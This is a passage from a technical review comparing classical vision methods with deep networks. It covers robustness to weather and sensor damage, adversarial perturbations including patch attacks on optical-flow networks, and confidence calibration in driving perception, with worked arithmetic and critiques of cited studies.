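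Vieira (2025), in *Comparing Performance of Preprocessing Techniques for Traffic Sign Recognition Using a HOG-SVM*, found that slightly blurring images of German traffic signs before computing HOG generally improved results by one or two percent, presumably because blurring removes noise that HOG would otherwise register as edges.

Temel and colleagues' explanation for haze is less convincing. They attribute the network's tolerance to its ability to learn spatial patterns directly from images, but the softmax classifiers on raw pixels were about as tolerant, even though they learn only one weight per pixel value and sign type.

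### Remaining accuracy and relative loss

Let *C* be a classifier's accuracy on clean pictures and *D* its accuracy on damaged ones. Its *remaining accuracy* is *D*, and its *relative loss* is

*(C − D) / C = 1 − D/C*.

Accuracy and relative loss of accuracy can rank classifiers in opposite orders, and they do in the traffic-sign data. In *Semantically Interpretable and Controllable Filter Sets*, the same team (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) looked again at the loss of colour. The two grey-value classifiers lost no accuracy, so they had the best possible relative loss. Yet they were less accurate than every other method at all but the most severe level.

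Snow produces a similar reversal. All the classifiers ended at about the same accuracy *D*, so the formula gives the highest relative loss to whichever started with the highest *C*. In a hypothetical case, one classifier falls from 90% to 30% accuracy in heavy snow, and another falls from 60% to 30%. The first loses two thirds of its accuracy and the second loses half, but they read equally many signs in the snow, and the first reads more on a clear day.

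Remaining accuracy matters more for the safety of a car on a snowy road, because the danger comes from the signs it misreads there. Relative loss indicates how far a good result in clear weather can be trusted in bad weather, which helps engineers decide which conditions to test or exclude from the operational design domain.

Prabhushankar and colleagues built a classifier that was accurate and stayed accurate as colour disappeared from the images. They trained a small network without labels, sorted its filters into those that respond to colour and those that respond to edges, and kept only the edge filters. They therefore used a learned model but chose which of its features the classifier would rely on.

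Both measures are averages, so neither shows what happens to a particular road user. In *Putting image manipulations in context*, Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2018) looked for the pictures in which moderate blur or haze most harmed a deep person detector. Still detecting the person in those pictures would have required lowering the detection threshold so far that false alarms became 1,000 to 100,000 times as frequent. These are the worst cases and reveal little about the typical one, but in each of them the detector had found the person before the blur or haze was added.

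A high score can also come from leaving out the hard pictures. Kaur, Karmakar and Imran (2026), in *Filtering-out poor-quality images for data preparation*, report an average accuracy of 93.8% on the CURE-TSR signs, compared with 77.5% for the best earlier method. They remove pictures below a quality threshold from both the training and the test data. If the filter keeps a share *q* of the test pictures, the system correctly reads 0.938*q* of all the test signs, which is less than 77.5% if the filter discards more than about 17% of the pictures. The car must still obey a sign whose picture was discarded, so discarding a picture may be better than misreading it only if the car then slows down or waits for a clearer frame.

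### Training with simulated damage

Developers commonly respond to brittleness by adding damaged pictures to the training data. Temel and colleagues tested three kinds of added pictures. Flipped copies of the real signs reduced average accuracy by 6.78%, partly because a flipped no-parking sign, which has one diagonal line, teaches the classifier something like a no-stopping sign, which has two. Damaged copies of 20 real pictures for each type of sign made almost no difference (−0.45%). Damaged pictures from the game engine, which showed new signs from new angles, helped in 72 of 84 combinations of classifier and damage. The table shows some of the changes in accuracy, averaged over the five levels.

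| Damage | Grey values, SVM | Colour, SVM | HOG, SVM | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens blur | +2.71 | +6.60 | +1.81 | −1.78 |
| Codec error | −1.21 | −0.82 | −1.61 | +2.40 |
| Noise | +1.58 | +0.58 | −0.90 | +2.25 |
| Rain | +1.28 | +2.75 | +2.34 | +0.69 |
| Snow | +2.81 | +0.48 | +0.92 | +4.34 |
| All twelve kinds | +2.39 | +2.02 | +0.20 | +2.22 |

Simulated training data helped the network more than the HOG classifier with an SVM, which hardly changed on average. The paper gives no margins of error, and differences of one or two points could be chance variation in training. Still, nothing in these results suggests that simulated training data worked on older classifiers but fails on networks, so the label *remedy lost* does not apply.

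### Current detectors in real weather

Deep object detectors still performed worse in bad weather and at night in recent tests. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime pictures and tested them on real fog, rain, snow and night scenes. Performance dropped most at night, by up to 62.90%. DETR, a transformer-based detector, was the least robust, keeping on average 69% of its clear-weather score.

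These figures are relative, so they don't show how well a detector performed to begin with. Mahin and colleagues call a detector "highly robust" if it keeps at least 90% of its score. A detector that fell from 0.20 to 0.19 would qualify, even though a score of 0.20 is too low to be useful.

The baseline is also a problem, because the clear pictures come from one dataset, BDD100K, and the bad-weather pictures from another, ACDC. Mahin and colleagues attribute the drop entirely to the conditions, but changing the dataset can itself lower performance, as it did for the HOG detector in 2011. Testing the five detectors on clear pictures from the places where ACDC was filmed would separate the two effects. The finding that buses are the most sensitive class is also tentative, because the fog pictures contain only 23 buses.

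Pictures of real weather are harder to collect than simulated ones, so it matters whether simulations are good enough. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested many networks that label every pixel of a street scene, using both artificially damaged pictures and real ones from ACDC. Averaged over all kinds of damage, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.759 (1 would be perfect). The correlation was 0.867 for snow, 0.349 for fog, and 0.270 for artificial brightening, the nearest available match for night. A high correlation means that networks that do well on the simulation tend to do well in reality, but the losses may still differ in size.

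CURE-TSR used different effects software for its images, so these figures do not apply to it directly. They are still a reason to trust its haze results less than its snow results, and the HOG classifiers performed worst relative to the network in haze.

*Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) compared deep detectors that combine cameras with lidar, and all of them lost more accuracy when the lidar data was damaged than when the camera images were. Developers can train a network for such failures by sometimes withholding one sensor's data. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) describes a network trained this way and tests it with missing camera views, fewer laser beams and a complete lidar blackout. A rule-based lidar algorithm would be a poor backup in a blackout because it would have no input.

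### The missing classical baseline

None of these driving tests includes a classical detector. The CURE-TSR team stopped comparing classical methods with deep learning when it moved from classifying cropped signs to finding signs in video. All the algorithms in the 2019 study used convolutional networks. Severe conditions reduced their precision (the share of reported signs that were correct) by 0.17 and their recall (the share of real signs they found) by 0.28.

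The word "classical" now sometimes refers to deep learning. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) use "classical supervised models" to mean convolutional networks and transformers. They built a dataset of more than a million images of traffic signs from around the world, with a special test for blurred and otherwise unclear ones. They describe earlier methods with hand-designed features as sensitive to changes in the environment, but the models they list for the benchmark include none of those methods. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) describe deep driver-assistance systems as highly sensitive to noise and changes in lighting. Both descriptions may be accurate, but they don't show whether deep learning is more or less sensitive than methods with hand-designed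 features.

The advantage of deep networks over HOG classifiers is well established on ordinary pictures. The results page of the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark lists accuracies of 99.71% for the best network, 98.84% for people and 95.68% for the best HOG entry, which makes about fifteen times as many errors as the network. The network could lose 4% of its accuracy in the rain and still match HOG's accuracy on the undamaged benchmark. So even if HOG had the smaller relative loss, a HOG classifier would not necessarily read signs better in the rain.

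Cost is no obstacle to a direct test. Vieira's HOG classifiers took three to five minutes to run on an ordinary laptop, with more than 50,000 pictures in the dataset. Until someone includes such a classifier in a current benchmark, brittleness to weather and sensor damage can't be labelled *different in degree*. It isn't even clear in which direction the difference would go. Modern networks may well be the more robust technique, given how much more varied their training data is. (Damage that an attacker designs for a particular network is another matter, and robustness to rain is no guide to it.)

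Anyone planning to use a classical detector as a backup would need one more number. If the network misreads a share *a* of the signs in heavy rain and the HOG classifier a share *b*, the share that both misread lies somewhere between

*max(0, a + b − 1)* and *min(a, b)*.

With error rates of *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.5, the two classifiers could both misread anything from none of the signs to 40% of them. If they never misread the same sign, the backup could in principle catch every error the first classifier makes, but if they share 40%, it would catch none. Temel and colleagues tested all seven classifiers on the same pictures, so they could have measured this overlap, but they reported only each classifier's own accuracy.

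## Deliberate perturbations: optical flow and edge-feature classifiers under attack

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to cause a wrong output. An attacker can search for the change that does the most harm to one particular classifier, whereas rain alters an image in the same way whichever classifier is used. The attacker's change can be so small that a person hardly notices it. Abrecht and colleagues count sensitivity to such inputs as brittleness, which they consider specific to deep learning, but a linear classifier can have the same weakness, and two lines of arithmetic are enough to show why.

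### Many small changes to a weighted sum

Suppose a linear classifier reads an image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It computes a score *f(x) = w · x + b*, like the SVM in the HOG detector, except that *x* holds the 10,000 pixel values themselves. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and somebody changes each pixel by 4/255, which is four of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

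If the attacker brightens every pixel that has a positive weight and darkens every pixel that has a negative one, all the changes push the score the same way, by a total of

*10,000 × 0.01 × 4/255 ≈ 1.57*.

If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by only

*√10,000 × 0.01 × 4/255 ≈ 0.016*.

The deliberate pattern is a hundred times as effective as the random one, although both change every pixel by the same amount. A pedestrian with a score of 1, the minimum that SVM training aims for, would still be classified correctly by a wide margin under the random pattern, but would be classified as background under the deliberate one.

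Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this argument and tested it on handwritten digits. Their linear classifier confused 3s and 7s in 1.6% of cases. A worst-case change of 0.25 per pixel raised its error rate to 99%. That change is plainly visible and far larger than 4/255, but people could still read the digits easily.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the score is also a sum over all the pixels, so it too grows with their number. They enlarged the digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, trained a linear SVM at each size, and found that changes of about the same visible strength fooled both. Splitting each pixel into four identical ones shows why. If each copy gets a quarter of the old weight, the score stays the same, and so does the sum of the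 absolute weights, which determines the worst-case shift, but random noise has less effect. More pixels therefore widen the gap between deliberate and accidental damage without making the deliberate damage worse.

Tanay and Griffin also built a case where a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise on the left half and solid black or white on the right. The SVM learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. If each of the 5,000 pixels on the right had a weight of 0.01 and the boundary were at middle grey, black images would score −25 and white images +25. A change of 4/255 per pixel would shift the score by at most 0.78. An attacker would have to turn the right half grey to reach the boundary, and people could not identify the class then either.

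The worst-case shift is therefore dangerous only if it is large compared with the classifier's usual scores. That is more likely when many weak cues separate the classes, which is probably truer of pedestrians in a street than of black and white rectangles.

### Spam and PDF files

Research on such attacks began with classifiers that had no hidden layers. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace it to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a linear filter while keeping it readable. They object to the many papers that date the field from 2014, when the discovery that deep networks were also vulnerable drew wide attention.

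*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) describes attacks on detectors of malicious PDF files. The detectors counted about 100 keywords in the structure of each file, and the simulated attacker could add keywords but not remove them. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was nearly always enough to get a malicious file past a linear SVM. An SVM with a curved boundary was more resistant, and a neural network with one hidden layer seemed much more resistant still.

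The network was less robust than it appeared. The attack followed the slope of the classifier's score, and the network's score was nearly flat in many places, so the search often stopped almost immediately. When Biggio and colleagues also steered the search towards typical harmless files, it evaded the network considerably more often. An attack may therefore fail because of its own weakness, without showing that the classifier is robust.

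They also showed that an attacker does not need a copy of the detector. They trained substitutes on only 100 files each, labelled by the detector under attack, and the changes that fooled a substitute worked almost as well on the original detector. Researchers say such an attack *transfers*.

### Digits with and without hidden layers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples". Their main subject was deep networks, but they included linear classifiers in their experiments on handwritten digits. For each classifier, they estimated how much they had to change the training images before it misread every one. If *x* is the original image, *x′* the altered one and *n* the number of pixels, the size of a change is

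*√( Σ (x′<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>i</sub>)² / n )*.

The weight penalty in the table is a term in the training procedure that discourages large weights.

| Classifier | Errors on new digits | Average change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight penalty | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium weight penalty | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, strong weight penalty | 20% | 0.14 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
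| Network, two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |

Changes of almost the same size fooled the first linear classifier and the two networks. A stronger weight penalty made the linear classifier harder to fool but also caused more errors on ordinary digits. *Persistent Classification* (2024) returned to these models and found that the change needed to fool a model tended to be smaller in models with more parameters, so the similar sizes in the table may not be typical.

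Szegedy and colleagues also tried random noise at a strength of 0.1, which is more than the deliberate changes that fooled the first linear classifier. With this noise, that classifier misread 5.0% of the digits, no more than without noise, and the two networks made no errors. This control shows that the deliberate changes did damage because of their direction, not their size.

The attacks transferred much better from the networks to the linear classifier than the other way round. Images altered to fool the two networks made the first linear classifier err in 28.9% and 38.2% of cases. Images altered to fool the linear classifier made the networks err in only 2% and 3.9% of cases.

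The average change that fooled AlexNet, a deep network that recognises objects in photographs, was about 0.0065, which is a tenth of the figure for digits and practically invisible. Tanay and Griffin regard this as evidence that deep networks have a stronger form of the problem than linear classifiers, which can only be fooled on digits by changes that people notice. However, the two cases differ in the pictures as well as the classifier, and on identical digits the networks in the table were no easier to fool than linear classifiers.

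### A patch in a street scene

An attacker usually can't alter every pixel a car's camera records, but could place a printed pattern in its view. *Attacking Optical Flow* (Ranjan, Janai and colleagues, 2019) tested such patterns on software that estimates *optical flow*, the apparent movement of each pixel between one video frame and the next. A car can use optical flow to detect objects moving across its path.

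The classical approach is to look for a displacement *(u, v)* at every pixel that makes the difference

*I(x, y, t) − I(x + u, y + v, t + 1)*

as small as possible, where *I* is the brightness and *t* the number of the frame, while requiring neighbouring pixels to move in similar ways. The two classical methods in the study, LDOF and EpicFlow, do this with essentially hand-written procedures. LDOF works from changes in brightness and EpicFlow from a sparse set of matching points. A deep network learns to output the displacements directly.

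Ranjan and colleagues made separate patches for each of five networks, designed to reverse the direction of the estimated motion. They pasted the patches at random positions in street scenes from the KITTI driving dataset. They then made one shared patch for two of the networks, FlowNet2 and PWC-Net, and tested it on all five networks and both classical methods. The table gives the average distance, in pixels, between the estimated and true displacements.

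| Method | No patch | Own patch, 4.8% of the image | Shared patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 14.56 | 95.32 (+555%) | 86.12 (+492%) |
| FlowNet2 | 11.90 | 59.58 (+400%) | 36.13 (+203%) |
| SpyNet | 20.26 | 21.00 (+4%) | 20.39 (+1%) |
| PWC-Net | 11.03 | 12.52 (+13%) | 11.01 (0%) |
| Back2Future | 17.49 | 18.43 (+5%) | 17.44 (0%) |
| LDOF | 9.20 | Not tested | 9.17 (0%) |
| EpicFlow | 4.52 | Not tested | 4.66 (+3%) |

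A patch that covered about half a percent of the image could disturb FlowNetC's motion estimates in half of it. The estimates also deteriorated when the researchers printed the shared patch and filmed it, and recovered when a person covered the pattern.

Ranjan and colleagues conclude that classical methods are robust to these attacks, but they tested LDOF and EpicFlow only against a patch designed for two networks. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the same patch did no harm to PWC-Net, one of those networks, while a patch designed for PWC-Net alone raised its error by 13%. A patch designed for LDOF might also do more damage than the shared one, but the study includes no such patch.

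The percentages also hide differences in starting accuracy. SpyNet's 4% amounts to 0.74 pixels, because its error was large to begin with, while EpicFlow's 3% is only 0.14 pixels. EpicFlow was still the most accurate of the seven methods with the shared patch in view. (The networks had a handicap here, as Ranjan and colleagues used versions without any additional training on KITTI.)

If attackers know only the deep network, the shared patch is the more relevant test for someone designing a backup, and LDOF would have passed it. If attackers know about both methods, the designer needs to test a patch made for both.

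### One layer with a narrow view

FlowNetC's error rose by 555% and SpyNet's by 4%, so being a deep network doesn't fully explain the vulnerability. Ranjan and colleagues attributed the difference to the networks' overall design. FlowNetC and FlowNet2 compress the two frames into a short description, then expand it into a map of the motion. The other three networks first estimate the motion from a small, coarse version of the frames, then refine the estimate step by step, an approach taken from classical methods.

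*Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (Schrodi, Saikia and Brox, 2021) gives a counterexample, FlowNetS, which compresses and expands the frames just as FlowNetC does. Even a large patch in the worst possible position raised its error only from 14.33 to 17.92 pixels. FlowNetS lacks FlowNetC's *correlation layer*, which compares small regions of the first frame with regions of the second to find matches.

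To check whether this layer was responsible, Schrodi and colleagues ran FlowNetC on scenes with an adversarial patch and replaced the layer's output with its output for a patch of random noise. The error fell from 25.95 to 12.67. Replacing the information that bypasses the layer did not reduce the error.

The correlation layer in FlowNetC bases each comparison on a region of only 31 by 31 pixels. If a region that small contains only a repeating pattern, many displacements fit equally well. A person watching stripes through a small hole has the same difficulty, because the visible part looks the same after the stripes have moved by one stripe's width. Researchers knew this *aperture problem* from classical optical flow long before FlowNetC. PWC-Net and the more recent RAFT compare larger regions (631 by 631 and 106 by 106 pixels), which usually also contain something unambiguous.

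If this explanation is right, a repeating pattern should work without any optimisation. Schrodi and colleagues drew a striped patch by hand, and in the worst position it raised FlowNetC's error from 11.50 to 46.12, nearly as much as an optimised patch of the same size (52.66). They then built a deeper FlowNetC with a wider view and a newer training procedure, and the stripes raised its error only from 9.95 to 13.08. They also deliberately weakened RAFT by giving it FlowNetC's narrow first stage. Its worst error with the stripes was 19.12, compared with 8.69 for the normal RAFT.

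They also discovered that Ranjan and colleagues had made a mistake in the 2019 experiment by scaling the brightness values for FlowNetC and FlowNet2 differently from how the networks' developers had scaled them in training. With the correct scaling, the largest patch raised FlowNet2's error by 33%, from 10.07 to 13.36, even in the worst position, whereas the 2019 figure for random positions was 400%. FlowNet2's apparent collapse was therefore mainly due to how the researchers had prepared its input. FlowNetC remained vulnerable, with its error rising from 11.50 to 51.99. The mistake also affects the results for the classical methods, LDOF and EpicFlow, because the shared patch used against them came partly from FlowNet2 with incorrectly scaled input.

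### Later attacks on flow networks

*Detection Defenses* (Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2023) measured how far a patch shifts the estimated motion in the rest of the image. The average shift was 73.74 pixels for FlowNetC, 1.78 for the deeper version of it by Schrodi and colleagues, and 0.33 for RAFT. Two other recent networks, GMA and FlowFormer, averaged 0.56 and 0.57.

The study mainly tested whether filters that find and remove suspicious patches help. They made results worse for every network except FlowNetC. With one of the two filters, RAFT's shift rose from 0.33 to 1.45, and its error on ordinary scenes rose from 0.63 to 1.42, because the filter also removed harmless detail such as parts of cars. The other filter reduced FlowNetC's shift from 73.74 to 4.66, but the shift rose to 55.26 when Scheurer and colleagues designed a patch that took that filter into account.

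Networks that resist patches can still be vulnerable to faint changes across the whole image. Schrodi and colleagues changed each pixel by at most 0.02, or about five brightness steps, and could make flow networks output almost any motion they wanted. In one example, the estimated motion formed the number 42. They needed the network's weights and the exact pair of frames to do this. A single faint pattern meant to work on all images did little harm, so faint changes seem much harder to use against a moving car than a printed patch.

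*Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (2026) reports a physical attack on RAFT and PWC-Net. The estimated motion became chaotic or almost blank, which would make a moving object hard to track. None of these later experiments included LDOF, EpicFlow or another classical method, so the 2019 shared-patch experiment is still the only direct comparison between classical and deep optical flow.

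### HOG classifiers and borrowed perturbations

HOG adds up edges over whole cells, so it might average out faint changes to single pixels. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, using perturbations made for VGG16, a deep network. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, enlarged from 32 by 32 pixels to 64 by 64. They calculated HOG features from the perturbed images with several settings and passed these features to classifiers trained on clean images.

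With changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, the edge-feature classifiers lost 16.6% to 59.1% of their accuracy. AlexNet, a second deep network, lost 14.4%. The configuration most like the 2005 pedestrian detector, with the same cell and block sizes and a linear SVM, lost 31%. Hsain and colleagues conclude that hand-designed features give no inherent protection and that adversarial vulnerability is fundamental to image classification.

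Their conclusion agrees with the digit experiments of 2013, but the numbers are less reliable than they seem, because they fitted each classifier to all the clean images and then appear to have measured accuracy on the same images. The next table compares these results, for the basic HOG setting, with the cross-validation accuracy, where a classifier learns from four fifths of the images and classifies the rest.

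| Classifier | Clean images, cross-validation | Clean images, as reported | Perturbed images, as reported | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% | 34.8% |
| Kernel SVM (curved boundary) | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% | 58.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% | 44.1% |
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% | 41.0% |

The kernel SVM's 74.3% accuracy comes mostly from memorising its training images. The nearest-neighbour classifier benefits even more obviously, because it labels an image using the three most similar training examples, and for a training image one of those is the image itself. Perturbing an image moves it away from its stored copy, so some of the reported drop in accuracy is just the loss of a memorised answer. The kernel SVM does almost as well on perturbed images (31.0%) as on clean images it has never seen (33.4%), and the nearest-neighbour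 classifier does better on perturbed images than on unseen clean ones. A car's camera constantly supplies new images, so a detector on the road would have no memorised answers for them.

The 42.0% and 41.3% figures show that the linear SVM had memorised hardly anything, so its fall to 27.4% is the most credible result in the study.

Even so, it is unclear how much of that fall is related to VGG16. Unlike Szegedy and colleagues, Hsain and colleagues did not test random changes of the same size. This matters particularly for HOG because it registers ordinary pixel noise as false edges. If random changes also reduced the linear SVM to about 27%, the experiment would have measured sensitivity to noise rather than the transfer of an attack.

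One of the paper's findings fits this suspicion. Hsain and colleagues used two attacks, one that computes the perturbation in a single step and one that refines it over ten. The ten-step attack was more effective against VGG16, but the single-step attack did more harm to the classical classifiers in all 32 comparisons. They suggest that the ten-step attack adapts too closely to VGG16 to work elsewhere. They may be right, but simple noise damage would produce the same ranking, because the single-step attack changes practically every pixel by the full amount, while the ten-step attack probably changes many pixels by less. The ranking isn't peculiar to HOG, since AlexNet kept 77% accuracy after the single-step attack and 83% after the ten-step one.

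The comparison with AlexNet depends on the choice of measure, as it did for children and for cows. With the best HOG setting, the linear SVM's accuracy falls from 49.7% to 36.1%, while AlexNet's falls from 90% to 77%. Both lose 13 to 14 percentage points, but the SVM loses 27% of its original accuracy and AlexNet loses 14%. AlexNet's 90% was measured on training images, and its accuracy on new images was 84%.

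(There is a further oddity. To show that the perturbations were hard to see, Hsain and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between original and perturbed images, which is 1 for identical ones, and report an average of 0.83 for changes of 8/255. If *ε* is the change per pixel and *r* the typical brightness, the similarity should be about *1/√(1 + (ε/r)²)*, or 0.998 for *r* = 0.5. A value of 0.83 would require changes roughly ten times as large, so there is probably an error in either the images or the check.)

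Both gaps would be easy to close. CIFAR-10 comes with 10,000 separate test images, and random patterns of ±4/255 take no effort to produce.

### Dimension, learned features and architecture

When a score adds up many small contributions, as the HOG detector's does, a deliberate change to the inputs can do much more harm than a random one of the same size, because there are so many inputs. With 3,780 inputs, the worst-case shift in the score can be up to √3,780, or about 61, times the typical random one. An attacker could not reach that limit by altering the picture, because each pixel affects several HOG numbers at once. In a rule with a single input, a deliberate change has no such advantage over a random one. For example, to change whether MIT's Talos treated an object as moving, an attacker would have had to shift the object's measured speed all the way across the threshold.

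Learned features affect what the perturbation looks like. Tanay and Griffin point out that the worst-case pattern for a linear digit classifier resembles an average 3 minus an average 7, so a person can see what it does. For deep networks on photographs, the pattern looks like noise. The two kinds of classifier can still make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a linear classifier images they had altered to fool a deep network. When both classifiers got an image wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. This suggests that the network had learned something close to the linear classifier's weights, which would explain why attacks transfer from one to the other.

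Architecture made the largest measured difference. FlowNetC's shift under a patch was more than 200 times RAFT's, although both are deep networks. A carmaker would learn more about its exposure to patches from the size of the region its network compares than from knowing that it uses a network. The weakness arises because repeating patterns are ambiguous in the task itself, so a hand-written method that compared equally small regions would presumably have it too.

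Sensitivity to adversarial examples is therefore not specific to deep learning. The degree of sensitivity may differ between deep networks and classical methods, but the available comparisons don't establish this. The digit experiments gave nearly equal results, the optical-flow study did not test direct attacks on the classical methods, and the HOG study had no noise control.

*Remedy lost* is harder to decide. Adding adversarial examples to the training data helps deep networks in particular. Goodfellow and colleagues reduced one network's error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9% in this way, and they argue that a linear model lacks the flexibility to benefit as much. On the other hand, a linear classifier that works directly on pixels allows an exact check. If

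*|f(x)| > ε Σ |w<sub>i</sub>|*,

no change of up to *ε* per pixel can alter its decision on the image *x*. For a deep network, the corresponding calculation is only an approximation, and exact verification quickly becomes unmanageable. But the simple check does not carry over to the HOG detector either, because the step from pixels to HOG features is not linear. It would be a lost remedy only for a type of classifier that carmakers had little reason to use.

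## Confidence scores: calibration measured in 2005, 2017 and since

A wrong detection does less harm if it comes with a low confidence score. According to Willers and colleagues, the car can then give more weight to another sensor, start an emergency manoeuvre or hand control back to the driver. These responses require a score that matches the actual chance that the detection is right. Abrecht and colleagues count unreliable scores among the characteristics of deep networks and attribute most of the difficulty to the networks themselves. Measurements since 2005 only partly support this.

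### What a car does with a score

Let *p* be the probability that a pedestrian is ahead, *H* the harm of failing to brake for one, and *F* the harm of braking for nothing. Braking is the better choice when

*pH > (1 − p)F*, or *p > F / (F + H)*.

If *H* is nine times *F*, the car should brake whenever *p* exceeds 0.10. If the detector outputs 0.05 in situations where a pedestrian is present 15% of the time, the car will drive on when it should brake.

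A bad score can also spoil the evidence from a good sensor. Say a camera network gives a pedestrian a probability of 0.01 and a lidar system gives 0.90. If both answers were equally likely beforehand and the two sensors err independently, the fusion software multiplies the odds:

*(0.01 / 0.99) × (0.90 / 0.10) ≈ 0.09*,

which is a probability of about 8%. If the camera's figure should have been 0.10, the odds would be even and the probability 50%. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, make a similar point: when a network can't confidently say whether an obstacle is there, the car should rely more on its other sensors for braking.

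### Expected calibration error

A detector is *calibrated* if its scores match how often it is right, so that 80% of all detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. In general,

*P(correct | score = p) = p* for every *p*.

Few detections have exactly the same score, so researchers sort them into bins of similar scores. If bin *m* holds *n<sub>m</sub>* of the *n* detections, the *expected calibration error* (ECE) is

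*ECE = Σ (n<sub>m</sub> / n) × |accuracy<sub>m</sub> − average score<sub>m</sub>|*.

Take 600 detections with a score of 0.95, of which 85% are correct, and 400 with a score of 0.60, of which 55% are correct. The error is

*0.6 × |0.85 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.55 − 0.60| = 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08*.

The scores are wrong by 8 percentage points on average. Here they are too high in both bins, which is called *overconfidence*, but the ECE would be the same if they were too low by the same amounts.

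A low ECE doesn't make a score useful. Of these 1,000 detections, 73% are correct. A detector that scored them all 0.73 would have an ECE of zero, but the braking system could not use those scores to separate correct detections from incorrect ones. ECE also leaves out every pedestrian the detector missed, because they have no score.

### SVMs, boosted trees and the networks of 2005

The score *f(x)* of a linear SVM can be any number, so it is not a probability. A larger score only means that the window lies further from the boundary.

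*Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) examined how well various learning methods predict probabilities. The neural networks of the time did well, as did bagged trees, which average many decision trees. A conference abstract under the same title (Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2005) describes an experiment with seven learning methods, seven test problems and 2,000 models per problem. SVMs and boosted trees were not well calibrated.

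These were general classification problems, not images of pedestrians, but linear SVMs and boosting (as AdaBoost) were also the usual classifiers in pedestrian detectors with hand-designed features. Unreliable confidence is therefore not a new kind of problem, and in 2005 neural networks were among the better-calibrated methods.

Engineers could correct the scores afterwards. *Platt scaling* converts an SVM's score into a probability

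*q = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(a f(x) + c)</sup>)*,

with *a* and *c* fitted to labelled examples that the SVM did not train on. *Isotonic regression* fits a rising staircase instead of this fixed curve. After such corrections, boosted trees, SVMs and random forests gave the best probabilities of all the methods that Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana tested.

### Overconfident networks in 2017

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that newer networks were not well calibrated, unlike those measured in 2005. They compared several newer networks with LeNet, a small network design from 1998. The table shows some of their results. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories.

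| Images | Network | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet, 40 layers | 10.37% | 1.18% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet, 5 layers | 3.02% | 0.93% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| ImageNet | DenseNet, 161 layers | 6.28% | 1.99% |

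On CIFAR-100, LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was far above its accuracy.

The training loss may partly explain the poor calibration. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still reduce the loss by pushing the probability of each correct answer closer to 1. In one training run, errors on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse. Guo and colleagues also found higher calibration error in deeper and wider networks and in those trained with a weaker penalty on large weights, though they do not claim to have shown causes.

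*Temperature scaling*, their preferred correction, divides the network's raw scores by a constant *T* before converting them into probabilities. With two classes whose raw scores differ by *z*, the result is

*q = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z/T</sup>)*.

In the worked example, *T* = 1.7 lowers a confidence score of 0.95 to 0.85 and one of 0.60 to 0.56, which reduces the ECE from 0.08 to about 0.004. The highest-scoring class stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Developers need some labelled images to choose *T*, and the calculation takes a fraction of a second.

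Temperature scaling is Platt scaling with one parameter instead of two. A correction developed for SVMs therefore works on deep networks, at least for images like those used to fit it, so *remedy lost* does not apply. After scaling, the ResNet was better calibrated than LeNet on CIFAR-100. The experiment can't show whether deep networks are worse calibrated than shallow learned detectors, because every image classifier in it was a neural network.

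### Newer architectures, 2021

The trend of 2017 did not continue. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021). The best calibrated included vision transformers, which compare patches of an image with one another, and MLP-Mixers, which mix information between patches in a simpler way. Both types were also highly accurate and, unlike ResNets, do not rely on convolution.

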